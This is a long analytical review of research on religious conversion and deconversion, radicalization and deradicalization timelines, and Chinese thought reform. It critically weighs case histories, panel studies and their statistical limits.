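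The Christian Science Monitor's *Moments of truth* describes a modern conversion that could easily be retold as sudden. A missile explosion on a firing range blinded Neil Gussman, a young airman who was dismissive of religion. Most of his sight came back within a month. He places the turning point two months after the accident, when he became willing to pray and to acknowledge that God existed. A shorter account, saying only that an unbeliever lost his sight and found God, would sound just like the story of Paul's conversion in Acts.

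Hindsight can also make a sudden conversion look gradual. Stone found that even converts who could name the date often marveled at the path that had led them there. A believer who thinks that God was guiding her all along will look for early signs, and so will a psychologist who thinks that conversions develop unconsciously. The nurse might one day decide that her conversion began with her grandmother's rosary. Reports of gradual change therefore need checking against older records as much as reports of sudden change do.

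### The best cases for real suddenness

The largest collection of modern cases comes from the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca, who coined the term quantum change. *The phenomenon of quantum change* (2004) defines it as a sudden, dramatic and lasting transformation in a broad range of a person's feelings, thoughts and behavior. Religion is often involved but doesn't have to be. Miller says in *Featured Research* that the pair interviewed 55 people who had been through such a change.

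*Quantum Change* (Miller and C'de Baca, 2001) reports that more than four in five of the people interviewed about a sudden personal transformation said it took them completely by surprise. The experience often lasted only minutes, and many people could still give the date and hour. Some described an insight that grew out of their earlier life, while others felt an outside power acting on them. One woman had believed that good and evil were matters of individual perception. Afterward she believed in absolute evil, and for the first time she felt guilty about living with her boyfriend. This looks like a change in both her beliefs and her values. Personality traits seem to have changed less. Another person, for example, was still talkative and still struggled with a bad temper, though less than before.

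These interviews make it hard to dismiss sudden change as a convention of revivalism, since some of the stories have little to do with church. But Miller and C'de Baca sought out people who said they had changed suddenly, so the sample can't show how common such changes are. The interviews also took place eleven years after the event on average, so people had plenty of time to edit their stories in the way Edwards described. Their surprise isn't evidence against James, because people would also be surprised by a change that had developed outside their awareness.

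In 2004 the researchers published a ten-year follow-up of the original participants, on average about two decades after their experiences. Such a follow-up can test whether people keep to their new lives, which would be good evidence that the change wasn't a passing mood, but it can't establish what they were like in the months beforehand, when nobody was studying them.

Some of James's cases are dated more precisely. One Oxford graduate, a clergyman's son and a heavy drinker, traced his conversion to three o'clock in the afternoon of 13 July 1886, when he was reading a book to impress a young woman. He said he hadn't been troubled about his soul at all, but he had felt terrible remorse about his drinking for years and had often vowed to stop. So he seems to have valued a sober life long before he converted. He got drunk again the day after his conversion and gave up alcohol only after a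 further act of surrender. That week he lost his desire for drink and gained a devotion to God that lasted at least the nine years until he wrote his account.

One night in November 1829, Stephen Bradley went to bed feeling indifferent to religion. Five minutes later his heart began to race and he felt overwhelming happiness. His account was published within about a year. James lists this among the cases that gradual unconscious change doesn't easily explain, but it seems less sudden than that suggests. Bradley had considered himself a Christian since he was 14. There was a revival in his neighborhood, the new converts kept asking him whether he had religion, and he had just heard two frightening sermons on the Last Judgment. The experience greatly strengthened his commitment to a faith he already held.

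The hardest case to explain away is that of Alphonse Ratisbonne, a French Jew and freethinker who disliked Catholicism, all the more because his brother had become a priest. In Rome in 1842, a Catholic acquaintance persuaded him, half as a joke, to wear a religious medal and copy out a prayer to the Virgin Mary. A few days later, Ratisbonne went into a church while the acquaintance ran an errand, and saw a vision of the Virgin. The acquaintance found him on the floor in tears, and Ratisbonne asked for a priest. He wrote his account within months and later became a priest himself.

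Even Ratisbonne's conversion had some preparation. The words of the prayer had been running through his head for days, and the night before, he had dreamed of a black cross. James calls these conditions slight. They may have mattered, but thousands of other visitors to Rome must have had a pious friend and a bad dream without converting. Ratisbonne himself wrote that if a prophet had told him a quarter of an hour earlier what was about to happen, he would have thought the man mad.

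## What changes in converts and who converts

Alphonse Ratisbonne went from disliking Catholicism to serving it as a priest, but his story doesn't show whether he also became calmer or easier to get along with. In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) concluded that conversion barely affects basic traits, which psychologists usually measure as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). But it can profoundly change a person's goals, attitudes, behavior, identity and sense of what life means. They thought this was true of both sudden and gradual conversions.

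They also warned that most of the evidence relied on memory or came from comparing converts with other people at a single time, which can't show whether a church changed people's values or attracted people who already had them. Halama and Lačná also relied on memory in 2011, when they asked converts and their close acquaintances what the converts used to be like. Judging by these memories, the converts had become more stable, outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, which contradicts the 1999 conclusion. A prospective study doesn't rely on memory because it measures people before any of them convert.

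### Who converted in Hong Kong and Macau

For *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues recruited Chinese participants through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements and surveyed them six times over three years. Of the 455 who did not call themselves Christians at the start, 46 did by the last survey. Almost all of these converts had previously had no religion, and their average age was about 24. The researchers compared them with 92 people who stayed non-Christian and 92 who were Christians throughout, matched for gender, age, education and income.

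Traits, values and general beliefs about the world, such as whether hard work pays off, did not predict who would convert. A statistical model that combined them was not statistically significant and had an R² of 0.03, where 0 means that the model doesn't help with prediction at all. Even 0.03 overstates how well the model predicts, because it had 24 terms, and the same number of random variables would have produced an R² of about 0.05 on average.

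Having religious friends didn't predict conversion either, which is surprising given how much Lofland and Stark emphasized friendship. But Hui and colleagues asked about friends only in the first survey, so they would have missed any religious friends a student made later.

The odds of converting were 19.5 times as high among non-Christians who had said at the start that there is only one true religion as among those who had not. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 percent of the other non-Christians converted, an odds ratio of 19.5 would mean that about half of the people with this belief did. The estimate is very imprecise. Hui and colleagues give no margin of error, and the two printed figures that could be used to calculate it disagree. With the more cautious figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to about 100.

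The belief that exactly one religion is true is also hard to interpret, because someone who holds it but belongs to no religion may already have a particular one in mind. The researchers recruited partly through churches, so some of these people may have been partway to converting when the study began.

The null results are weak evidence that converts are no different from other people before converting, because 46 converts are too few to reliably detect modest differences. A comparison of 46 converts with 92 others would give a statistically significant result about 80% of the time if the real difference were half a standard deviation, but little more than 25% of the time if it were a quarter of a standard deviation.

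Distress may be one such modest difference. The future converts were somewhat more anxious at the start than the matched non-Christians, although a joint test of anxiety, stress and depressive mood did not detect a difference. In an earlier prospective study, Kirkpatrick (1997) found that women who were anxious in close relationships were more likely than other women to convert within four years, but found no such link among men. Both findings suggest a much weaker link between distress and conversion than converts' own recollections do. In a 1982 study by Ullman, 80 percent of converts to four religions recalled emotional turmoil before they converted.

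### Which values moved

The converts' values changed, mostly toward those of the Christians. Tradition and benevolence became more important to them, and the importance of achievement fell more steeply than in the other two groups. The importance of power rose among the non-Christians but hardly changed among the converts. The Big Five traits changed no differently in converts than in the other two groups, as Paloutzian and colleagues would have expected.

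The converts' conformity fell, although Christians usually score high on it. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a secular society means defying the people around you, and they expect conformity to recover as converts spend more time with other Christians.

Only these five of the ten values showed a significant difference between the groups. If conversion had no effect, ten tests would produce an average of half a false positive, so the five significant results are unlikely to all be flukes. The differences are small, however. Hui and colleagues report partial eta squared, which here is the share of the variation in people's changes that is associated with their group. It ranged from 0.035 to 0.057, so at least 94 percent of the variation was associated with other factors, including noise.

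The published test results imply that converts' benevolence scores rose on average by 0.43 times the spread of their individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the converts scored lower than before. If scores fluctuated as much as in the Dutch values panel, the average rise was about 0.4 standard deviations in three years. The average Dutch adult would need about twenty years to change that much, even at the fastest rate of drift in that panel. But scores in the Christian and non-Christian comparison groups fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on the same measure, so these mostly young people had less settled values than the Dutch.

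Some of the scales were unreliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items in a scale agree, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. It was 0.83 for benevolence but only 0.35 for tradition and 0.30 for hedonism. Such noise usually hides changes instead of creating them, which may be why hedonism didn't seem to change. The tradition scale has a different problem, because one of its items is the word "devout". A convert who rates only that word higher will score higher on tradition without caring any more about custom.

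The study can't show when values changed, because the researchers measured them only in the first and last surveys. A student who lost interest in success in the first year and joined a church in the third would look the same as one who joined first and lost interest later. Hui and colleagues think the new values are more likely to be a result of conversion than a cause. This fits the converts' ordinary starting scores, but the values could still have changed before conversion.

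Other studies support the result for tradition better than the remaining results. In *Causal Relationship Between Religiosity and Value Priorities*, with a Chinese sample of 3,248, having a religious affiliation predicted a rise in tradition about three years later and a decline in self-direction, hedonism and security. It did not predict a rise in benevolence.

*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) found that newly religious Americans tended to value tradition, conformity and security more than Americans without a religion did. They valued security even more than people who had always been religious. One of the researchers says in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *‘Residue effect’* that they couldn't tell whether the new religion had taught people to value security or whether people who valued security had sought out a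 religion. So the most consistent finding is that converts come to value tradition, which is also the value closest to the definition of conversion.

### Traits in two national panels

Yearly population surveys can show whether traits change before or after a person changes religion. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used 11 waves of data on about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) used nine years of data from New Zealand and also measured honesty-humility, a trait that combines modesty with a lack of greed. A blog post on the religion website Patheos summarizes the New Zealand results.

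| Panel | Converts | People who left a religion |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | At conversion, emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness fell | At deconversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness fell |
| New Zealand | No change beforehand; afterward, honesty-humility, conscientiousness and neuroticism rose | Beforehand, honesty-humility rose and agreeableness fell |

Bleidorn and colleagues describe the Dutch changes as generally small and found no change in well-being in either group. Patheos reports the direction of the New Zealand changes but not their size.

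The only change in converts found in both panels was a decline in emotional stability. In Hong Kong and Macau, by contrast, converts' anxiety and stress fell more than other people's. Patheos suggests that converting in a largely secular country like New Zealand may isolate people and unsettle their identity. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hui and colleagues describe their converts as a minority in a highly secular society. On the whole, the panels support the 1999 conclusion about traits, because the known changes are small and their direction varies from place to place.

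The clearest change before conversion was in behavior. Dutch converts prayed more and went to services more often as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not grow stronger. This fits Williams's argument that belonging to a religious group can come before belief. It also means that someone may first call himself a Christian on a survey well after the process of conversion began.

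Belief and traits may also influence each other more gradually. *Transactional effects between personality and religiosity* (Lenhausen, Schwaba and colleagues, 2023) analyzed yearly data on over 12,000 Dutch adults. People who became more agreeable or extraverted later believed in God more strongly, and people whose belief grew later became more agreeable. The other Big Five traits had no such link with belief, and none of the five had such a link with prayer or attendance at services. Most of these people never changed religion, so the finding doesn't conflict with the fall in agreeableness among converts.

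Bleidorn and colleagues did not analyze values, although the same Dutch panel collects data on them. Combining those data with the data they did analyze could show the year in which a convert's values changed, which the survey in Hong Kong and Macau could not.

Research on teenagers suggests that other changes can appear within a year. Schnitker, Felke and colleagues (2014), in *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life Summer Camp*, tested campers before a Christian summer camp and again a year later. A third reported a religious transformation at camp, and these campers improved more over the year than the others in well-being and in qualities such as patience and gratitude.

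However, measurements taken in the first week after a conversion are probably a poor guide to lasting change. Schnitker and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which Paloutzian found a very strong sense of purpose among people who had converted within the past week. Those who had converted a month earlier had no more purpose than non-converts, and those who had converted six months earlier had moderately more. Paloutzian compared different people at each stage, so the dip at one month may be due to chance.

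### What former believers keep

Herd and colleagues predict that people who leave a religion may keep some of its values, and give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. *Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) compared three groups of Belgians: 126 who were raised religious and still believed in God, 123 who were raised religious but no longer believed, and 123 nonbelievers with no religious upbringing. The table gives each group's average ratings on a six-point scale, where higher numbers mean that a value matters more.

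| Value | Still believe | Former believers | Never religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 |
| Hedonism | 4.31 | 4.61 | 4.87 |
| Power | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.61 |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 |
| Universalism | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 |

The former believers value tradition and conformity about as much as people who were never religious. They value power about as much as believers do, but age may explain this. The believers were 40 on average, the former believers 32 and the never religious 25. The differences in power and hedonism were no longer significant once Saroglou and colleagues accounted for age and gender.

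The difference in benevolence remained after this correction and was associated with a religious upbringing rather than current belief, as Herd and colleagues would predict, but it was less than a fifth of a point. Universalism, which covers justice for strangers and so is closer than benevolence to helping the poor, was almost the same in all three groups. A former Christian who still wants to help the poor may be like most other Belgians in this respect.

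In ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?*, Schwadel and his collaborators describe a survey that followed American teenagers into their twenties. Those who had left religion valued security, conformity and tradition less than those who stayed, but more than those who had never been religious. The researchers call what remains of these values a religious residue. The difference in benevolence between former believers and the never religious was not statistically significant. So the Americans seem to have kept some of the conservative values that the Belgians had dropped, and neither study gives strong evidence that benevolence outlasts faith.

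Religion seems to have less lasting influence on political views after people leave it. *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* (Petrova, 2025) describes research by Van Tongeren and colleagues on eight samples from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. In most samples, former believers were more liberal than believers and close to people who had never been religious. Only one sample, of 1,857 adolescents and young adults, allowed the researchers to test the order of events. In that sample, people tended to leave religion first and become more liberal afterward.

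Values may change earlier than political views. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed Chinese Protestants for three years and concluded that beliefs and values might begin to change long before a person leaves the faith. Of the Big Five traits, only low emotional stability predicted who would leave. *Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians' church attendance* (Hui, Lau and colleagues, 2015) found that among Christians who weren't going to church, those who put more weight on self-direction, stimulation and power were more likely to give up their faith. Values therefore predicted leaving Christianity, although they had not predicted joining it, possibly because Christians who have stopped going to church have already begun to leave.

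*Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) looks furthest back, with measurements taken on average about eight years before the report of deconversion and eight years after. The data cover 502 people and come from two decades of research in Germany and the United States. People who later left their childhood religion already rated themselves as less religious and had less faith in its texts and teachings. They were also more open to experience, less extraverted and less close to other people. After leaving, they were more inclined to enjoy hard thinking. Jouffroy, James's example of a man who had stopped being a Christian long before he knew it, may be typical of people who leave.

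People who leave a religion can still find it a shock. Grupa and Zarzycka (2025) interviewed five former Catholics aged 15 to 18 for *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, and all five described intense distress at the beginning. One said the idea of going to hell for leaving the church had stuck with her.

Values that depended on rewards from the church should fade after a person leaves. Van Tongeren and colleagues found no sign of gradual fading in political views, but former believers' politics already resembled those of people who were never religious, so there was little difference left to fade. In an earlier version of their abstract, Chen and Streib wrote that a drift toward religious irrelevance appears to overturn the signs of a residue. But they mainly measured religiousness, personality and well-being, and people can lose interest in religion without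 caring less about others.

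## Radicalization: pathways, timing and return

Radicalization is movement toward extreme political or religious views, or toward violence on their behalf. It can overlap with religious conversion, since many American jihadists grew up in another faith and became Muslims before or as they radicalized. The evidence is weaker than for conversion because researchers who study terrorists mostly work backward from court records, news reports and interviews, whereas Hui and colleagues surveyed people before they converted to Christianity.

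### Opinion and action

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many researchers described terrorism as the last step in a fixed sequence. In Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase" model of 2005, a person climbs from a sense of injustice to the killing of civilians, one floor at a time. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko think such models obscure an important distinction between opinions and actions. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017), they put the two in separate pyramids, each with fewer people toward the top.

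| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal duty to use violence for the cause | Terrorists: break the law and target civilians |
| Third | Justifiers: think violence for the cause is right | Radicals: break the law for the cause |
| Second | Sympathizers: believe in the cause but don't justify violence | Activists: take legal political action |
| Base | Neutral: don't care about the cause | Inert: do nothing for it |

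A person can skip levels, move down as well as up, and stand high in one pyramid and low in the other.

Polls suggest that many people hold radical opinions without acting on them. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 50,000 adult Muslims in the United States, and as many in Britain, think suicide bombing in defense of Islam is at least sometimes justified. Perhaps a few hundred in either country have acted. They therefore claim that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic, 2025) cites American figures of 8 percent who would sometimes justify violence and 0.01 percent who engage in terrorism, or one person engaged in terrorism for every 800 who would justify violence. Both ratios depend on how strictly radical opinion is defined. Someone who tells a pollster that violence is "sometimes" justified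 may be thinking of a distant war, and people who feel a personal duty to fight presumably act more often.

Part of the explanation is that attitudes predict behavior poorly, especially extreme behavior. McCauley and Moskalenko point out that about 45 percent of American college students report having had suicidal thoughts, but only 5 percent ever attempt suicide. People also need the means and an opportunity to act. Humam al-Balawi praised jihad on the internet for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan.

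Even among committed extremists, approval of violence doesn't distinguish well between those who use it and those who don't. Bastiaens and colleagues describe interviews with 129 former radicals and extremists from twelve countries, 30 of whom had committed violence. Of those 30, 87 percent had supported violence, compared with 76 percent of the others. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

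Some people also act without first holding radical ideas. They may follow a brother or a girlfriend into a group, want status or excitement, or start with small favors for militants and move on to larger ones. So an attack is weak evidence that the attacker's outlook had changed deeply.

### The search for significance

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has proposed how these motives fit together. He thinks people have a basic need to matter and to be respected by others, and that the process starts when something makes this need urgent. *From Oppression to Violence* lists three possible triggers: a loss of significance, such as a humiliation; the threat of such a loss; or a chance to gain a great deal of significance, for instance by becoming a hero.

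Suppose a warehouse worker loses his job after his manager mocks him in front of the whole shift. He could regain his self-respect in many ways, such as finding better work or coaching a football team. But then he hears in videos that his people are under attack everywhere and that those who fight back are heroes. This is the narrative, in which violence is a way to matter. His two cousins believe it too, and they admire him when he talks about fighting. They are the network, the people who approve of the narrative and reward him for acting on it.

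Kruglanski also explains why the worker's other concerns don't stop him. Normally a person's needs restrain one another. A man who craves respect, for example, also wants to stay out of prison and see his children. According to *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism*, when one need becomes dominant it suppresses the others, which weakens this restraint. The need alone isn't enough for violence, however. The article gives the example of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and also had a small network that included Terry Nichols.

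If Kruglanski is right, radicalization need not change a person's most basic goal. The warehouse worker still wants respect, but he has found a new way to get it and cares less about everything else.

The evidence that rejection and similar experiences are a first step toward radicalization is mixed. *Grassroots community actors leading the way* describes work in which Kruglanski and colleagues linked failure at work, rejection and abuse to the pursuit of extremist goals. This is a correlation, and extreme views could also lead to rejection, since people who hold them lose friends. *The abortion divide* cites growing evidence that social exclusion contributes to radicalization, and says it does so by strengthening people's identification with their own group. But experiments that make people feel excluded can measure only attitudes and mild behavior, not terrorism.

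Estimates of hardship among radicalized people vary widely. The political scientist Jytte Klausen and her students compiled dated biographies of 135 American jihadists for *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, 2016). They found a trauma in 26 and a personal crisis, such as addiction or imprisonment, in 37. Both figures are probably too low, because court documents rarely discuss a defendant's childhood. Vision of Humanity's *How the far right is recruiting youth online* cites the Global Terrorism Index 2026, which puts the share of radicalized minors with a history of neglect or psychological abuse at 87 percent. It is impossible to know how much this history matters without the same figure for similar minors who did not radicalize.

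Most of the evidence for the second step concerns opinions. *Radicalization Leading to Violence* tested Kruglanski's account with questionnaires on social alienation and support for political violence, which measure only movement up the opinion pyramid. McCauley and Moskalenko summarize experiments on a related theory, in which thinking about death increased Iranian students' support for suicide missions against the United States. This shows that support for violence can shift quickly, but not that the shift lasts or that anyone would act on it. The narrative may also come last. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman found people who joined a militant group through friends or relatives and adopted its ideology only afterward.

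The network step has the most support from life histories. Of Klausen's 135 jihadists, 93 had immersed themselves in a group of like-minded extremists, nearly always before they publicly said they wanted to act. START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, found a similar pattern across ideologies in PIRUS (Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States), its database of American extremists. About half of the people it analyzed belonged to a close, insular group, and a tenth were loners. This doesn't prove that friends cause radicalization, because people who already lean toward a cause look for others who share it.

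McCauley and Moskalenko also object that the theory is very general. It treats revenge, injustice and devotion to a leader as forms of one quest, and they don't see how it differs from the older idea that people become aggressive when they have less status than they think they deserve. In a 2010 study, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups felt excluded from society to some degree, and many people in both had been through an identity crisis. A loss of significance may therefore help explain why people adopt radical opinions without explaining which of them turn violent.

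### How long it takes

Klausen measured the time from the first sign of interest in jihadist ideology to one of three endpoints: an arrest that led to conviction, death in a terrorist act, or departure to join a group abroad. She had enough information to do this for 125 people.

| Group | Median time in months |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 |
| Raised Muslim | 37 |
| Converts to Islam | 54 |
| Women | 28 |
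| Men | 52 |
| Began before 2010 | 64 |
| Began in 2010 or later | 18.5 |

The slowest quarter took more than seven years, and the fastest quarter typically took one to two. Klausen attributes the shorter times after 2010 partly to social media and partly to the Islamic State's willingness to accept nearly anyone. Twenty-six of the 55 people who began in 2010 or later had their first contact with extremism online, compared with 17 of the 80 who began earlier.

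But the design of the study exaggerates the change. Suppose half of all recruits take one year and the other half take six, whatever year they begin. If a researcher's records end in 2015, the only people in them who began in 2013 will be those who took one year. Klausen's cases run to about 2015, so slow recruits from the later group could not yet appear. Police can also shorten a measured timeline by making an arrest sooner. Ten of the 26 people who began online after 2010 were caught after making contact with an undercover agent.

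PIRUS shows a much smaller change. START's *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018) reports that the average time between an American foreign fighter's first exposure to extremist beliefs and first attempt to travel fell from about 18 months in 2005 to 13 in 2016. A few slow cases can raise these averages. START calls the evidence preliminary and says the figure varies considerably from year to year, which is unsurprising because the brief counts only 116 people over twelve years, or about ten a year, whose sole extremist activity was foreign fighting.

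Recent claims are more dramatic. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026) reports that the average time to radicalize fell from 16 months in 2002 to "a few months today". The institute's website, Vision of Humanity, puts the current average at a matter of weeks and gives no method. Defence24's *Is terrorism in retreat* reports the institute's findings more cautiously, saying that radicalization now often takes only a few weeks. It also gives averages of 18 months for 2005 and 13 for 2016, which are START's figures for American foreign fighters. If the historical figures come from adults who tried to reach war zones and the current one comes from teenagers on social media, comparing them reveals little about how much radicalization has sped up.

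Two recent American cases took much longer than a few weeks. The Jerusalem Post describes an Anti-Defamation League timeline of Natalie Rupnow and Solomon Henderson, teenagers who committed school shootings in December 2024 and January 2025. Both had joined the same website for violent videos in June 2023, about a year and a half earlier.

All these records start from people who came to the attention of the authorities. Klausen concedes that her sample may lean toward incompetent would-be terrorists. Jensen, Kane and Akers, in *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS)*, describe an update that added 955 people charged with extremist crimes between 2019 and 2021, bringing the database to 3,203 people. Someone who reads jihadist websites for a year and then loses interest will probably never appear in such a database. This is a problem for risk-assessment tools. According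 to GNET's *Understanding Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremist Activity Online* (2026), little is known about how violent extremists' online behavior before an attack differs from that of nonviolent ones.

More detailed biographies, such as those in CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (2025), may help with some questions. The database covers the life histories of 319 American domestic extremists, with an emphasis on trauma and psychological background, but its sample is also drawn from offenders.

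Tibby (2026), in *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism*, studied people whom the New Zealand police had placed in a category for cases with no coherent ideology. More than half left the category within twelve months. The police reclassified people as new details emerged, so many of those who left may not have changed their views.

### A departure that looked sudden

In late 2014 Hoda Muthana, a 20-year-old business student from Alabama, told her family that she was going on a class trip. The next day she phoned her sister and revealed that she had left to join the Islamic State in Syria. Klausen's account of the case includes several earlier steps:

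- In 2012, while still in high school, Muthana became interested in jihadism.
- In 2013 she graduated and reportedly became more devout. Her father gave her a smartphone and checked it regularly, but found only apps about Islam. She kept a Twitter account hidden from him and used it to talk to supporters of the Islamic State.
- In November 2013 she began planning to move to Syria.
- About a year later she used her tuition money to buy the plane ticket.

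The change her family discovered in a day had therefore taken about two years. They had noticed that she was more religious, but this is also true of many teenagers who never join a terrorist group. The dates of her first interest and first plans come from what she told a journalist after she had left, and her account, like a convert's, may be tidier than what happened. The hidden account and the diverted tuition money are better evidence that she had prepared.

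The attack in Nice on July 14, 2016, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 86 people, looked sudden for another reason. Bastiaens and colleagues write that he had returned to practicing Islam only three months earlier and that signs of religious radicalization appeared two weeks before the attack. However, he had been planning it for up to a year. His new ideology may really have developed within weeks, but it can't have given him the original idea.

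The best evidence for very fast radicalization comes from four people in Klausen's study who radicalized in six months or less, all in 2014 or 2015. In each case, someone close to the person had drawn them in. Jaelyn Young, a college student and former cheerleader, converted to Islam in April 2015 and had attracted the FBI's attention by May. She and her fiancé, Mohammed Dakhlalla, were later arrested as they tried to fly to Turkey to join the Islamic State. Dakhlalla, an imam's son, had shown no outward sign of militancy before they got together, and Young told the FBI that she had led him into it. His case fits McCauley and Moskalenko's view that love can move a person to act, though it is unclear how far he came to share her beliefs.

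### Whether recruits' values change

Klausen's biographies record behavior such as growing a beard, leaving school or threatening people online, which doesn't directly measure values. Like the accountant who joined a church, some recruits may have changed only their factual beliefs, for instance coming to think the West is waging war on Islam, and then acted on values they already had.

McCauley and Moskalenko describe Clayton Waagner, an American opponent of abortion whose behavior changed abruptly. He turned to radical action as he held his stillborn granddaughter and thought of all the similar bodies lost to abortion. He later shut down clinics across the country with anthrax threats. McCauley and Moskalenko attribute the change to his unusual sympathy for those he saw as victims, which suggests that the moment strengthened a value he already held.

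Emerson Begolly, a young man from Pennsylvania, showed some interest in the far right and posed in a Nazi uniform before he helped run an online forum affiliated with Al Qaeda. Someone who can move between such different causes may care more about belonging, status or violence than about either doctrine, as Kruglanski's account would suggest. But Begolly's father was reportedly a right-wing extremist, so Begolly's far-right phase may have been mostly imitation.

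Joining a group can also change what people want. The sociologist Donatella della Porta studied underground groups that included Italian and German leftists, Basque nationalists and Al Qaeda. She found that small cells cut off from their sympathizers became less concerned with their original cause and more concerned with protecting and avenging their own members. Herd and colleagues would call this motivation drift. In these groups, the clearest change in goals came after people had committed themselves to violence. (Deliberate coercion by a group is a separate matter.)

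### Leaving a movement and giving up its values

Researchers use "disengagement" to mean leaving an extremist group or no longer taking part in its activities. Deradicalization means giving up the extremist outlook as well. *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (2026) defines it as a social and psychological process that changes a person's attitudes and produces a new identity.

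Leaving a militant group and losing belief in its cause can happen separately. A man may leave because he is tired of the group's quarrels and still hope that it wins. Another may have stopped believing years ago but stay because he fears his comrades. Some time after reaching Syria, Muthana phoned her parents to ask for money to come home. They refused, and when she next called she had married an Australian fighter. Her request shows that she wanted to leave, but she may have been frightened or homesick rather than disillusioned with the Islamic State.

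Programs that help extremists leave don't always separate changing their behavior from changing their values. *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* (2025) reviewed such programs around the world and found more than a dozen promising psychological approaches, many of them focused on changing behavior. In most cases it was unclear what the treatment consisted of or was supposed to achieve. According to the 2026 study of deradicalization programs, European and North American programs struggle to measure their impact. If a program records only whether people commit new crimes, it can't distinguish a man who has changed his values from one who has kept them but wants to stay out of prison.

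Longer-term accounts suggest that recovery can continue well after a person rejects the ideology. *Disengagement and reintegration as psychosocial capacity-building after violent extremism* (2026) followed former extremists through therapy. They had abandoned the ideology before therapy began but still had trouble managing their emotions, trusting what other people told them and making sense of their own lives. People who seek therapy probably have more of these problems than other former extremists, so the study can't show how common the problems are. It also wasn't designed to test whether therapy works.

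*The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) suggests that programs might do better at stopping extremist action if they gave up trying to change opinions. This follows from the two pyramids, since most people who hold extreme opinions never act on them. A program that took this advice could succeed without changing anyone's values.

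## Indoctrination, recruitment workshops and psychedelic drugs

Programs that try to draw people out of extremist movements rarely record whether anyone's values changed. Efforts to move adults toward a new outlook have somewhat better records of how many people changed. Chinese jailers tried to turn Western prisoners into Communists in the early 1950s, the Unification Church invited Londoners to weekend workshops in the 1970s, and researchers have more recently given volunteers measured doses of psychedelic drugs. The evidence from these efforts is closer to experimental evidence than most research on conversion or radicalization, because many adults received roughly the same treatment and the records include people who didn't change.

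### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1951 as a translation of a Chinese colloquialism. The Chinese Communists' own name for their program means something like "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton describes the program's two elements as confession, in which a person renounces his past as evil, and re-education, which remakes him as a Communist.

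In *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein describes how the most thorough Chinese prisons carried out thought reform on Western civilians. He calls the first phase unfreezing. Guards put the new prisoner in a cell with Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform. Nobody told him the charges, but everyone treated his guilt as obvious. His cellmates humiliated him day and night for weeks or months and demanded a sincere confession, though he had no idea what to confess. He received no letters from home, and if he was manacled, he depended on his cellmates to feed him.

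The second phase, changing, began when he saw that his cellmates really believed in reform. He grew close to one or more of them and learned to judge his past from "the people's standpoint". An innocent letter about a trip through farmland might now look to him like economic intelligence for the American enemy. Once he started to confess in these terms, the others supported him and his isolation ended.

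Much of this pressure relied on values the prisoner already had. He could hardly object to unselfishness or the good of humanity, and his cellmates kept pointing out his lapses, such as taking up too much room when he slept. Thought reform also changed what such words meant, which Herd and colleagues would call representation drift. In study groups across China, Schein writes, being unselfish meant being willing to pay ever higher taxes.

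Lifton interviewed 25 Western civilians in Hong Kong after China expelled them. All 25 had confessed, some within days. Father Luca, an Italian priest, had resolved to say nothing false, but after two weeks he would say almost anything his interrogators wanted. Yet Lifton considered only one of the 25 a truly successful convert, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon. Three or four years after their release, most of the group felt more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

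So every prisoner complied, and about 4 percent (one in 25) adopted the new outlook for good. With so few prisoners, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percent. The 4 percent figure also averages over very different prisons. Schein estimates that perhaps 50 of the several hundred Westerners arrested went through the full process he describes. Many of the others went through only a routine version, and some spent their sentences in solitary confinement.

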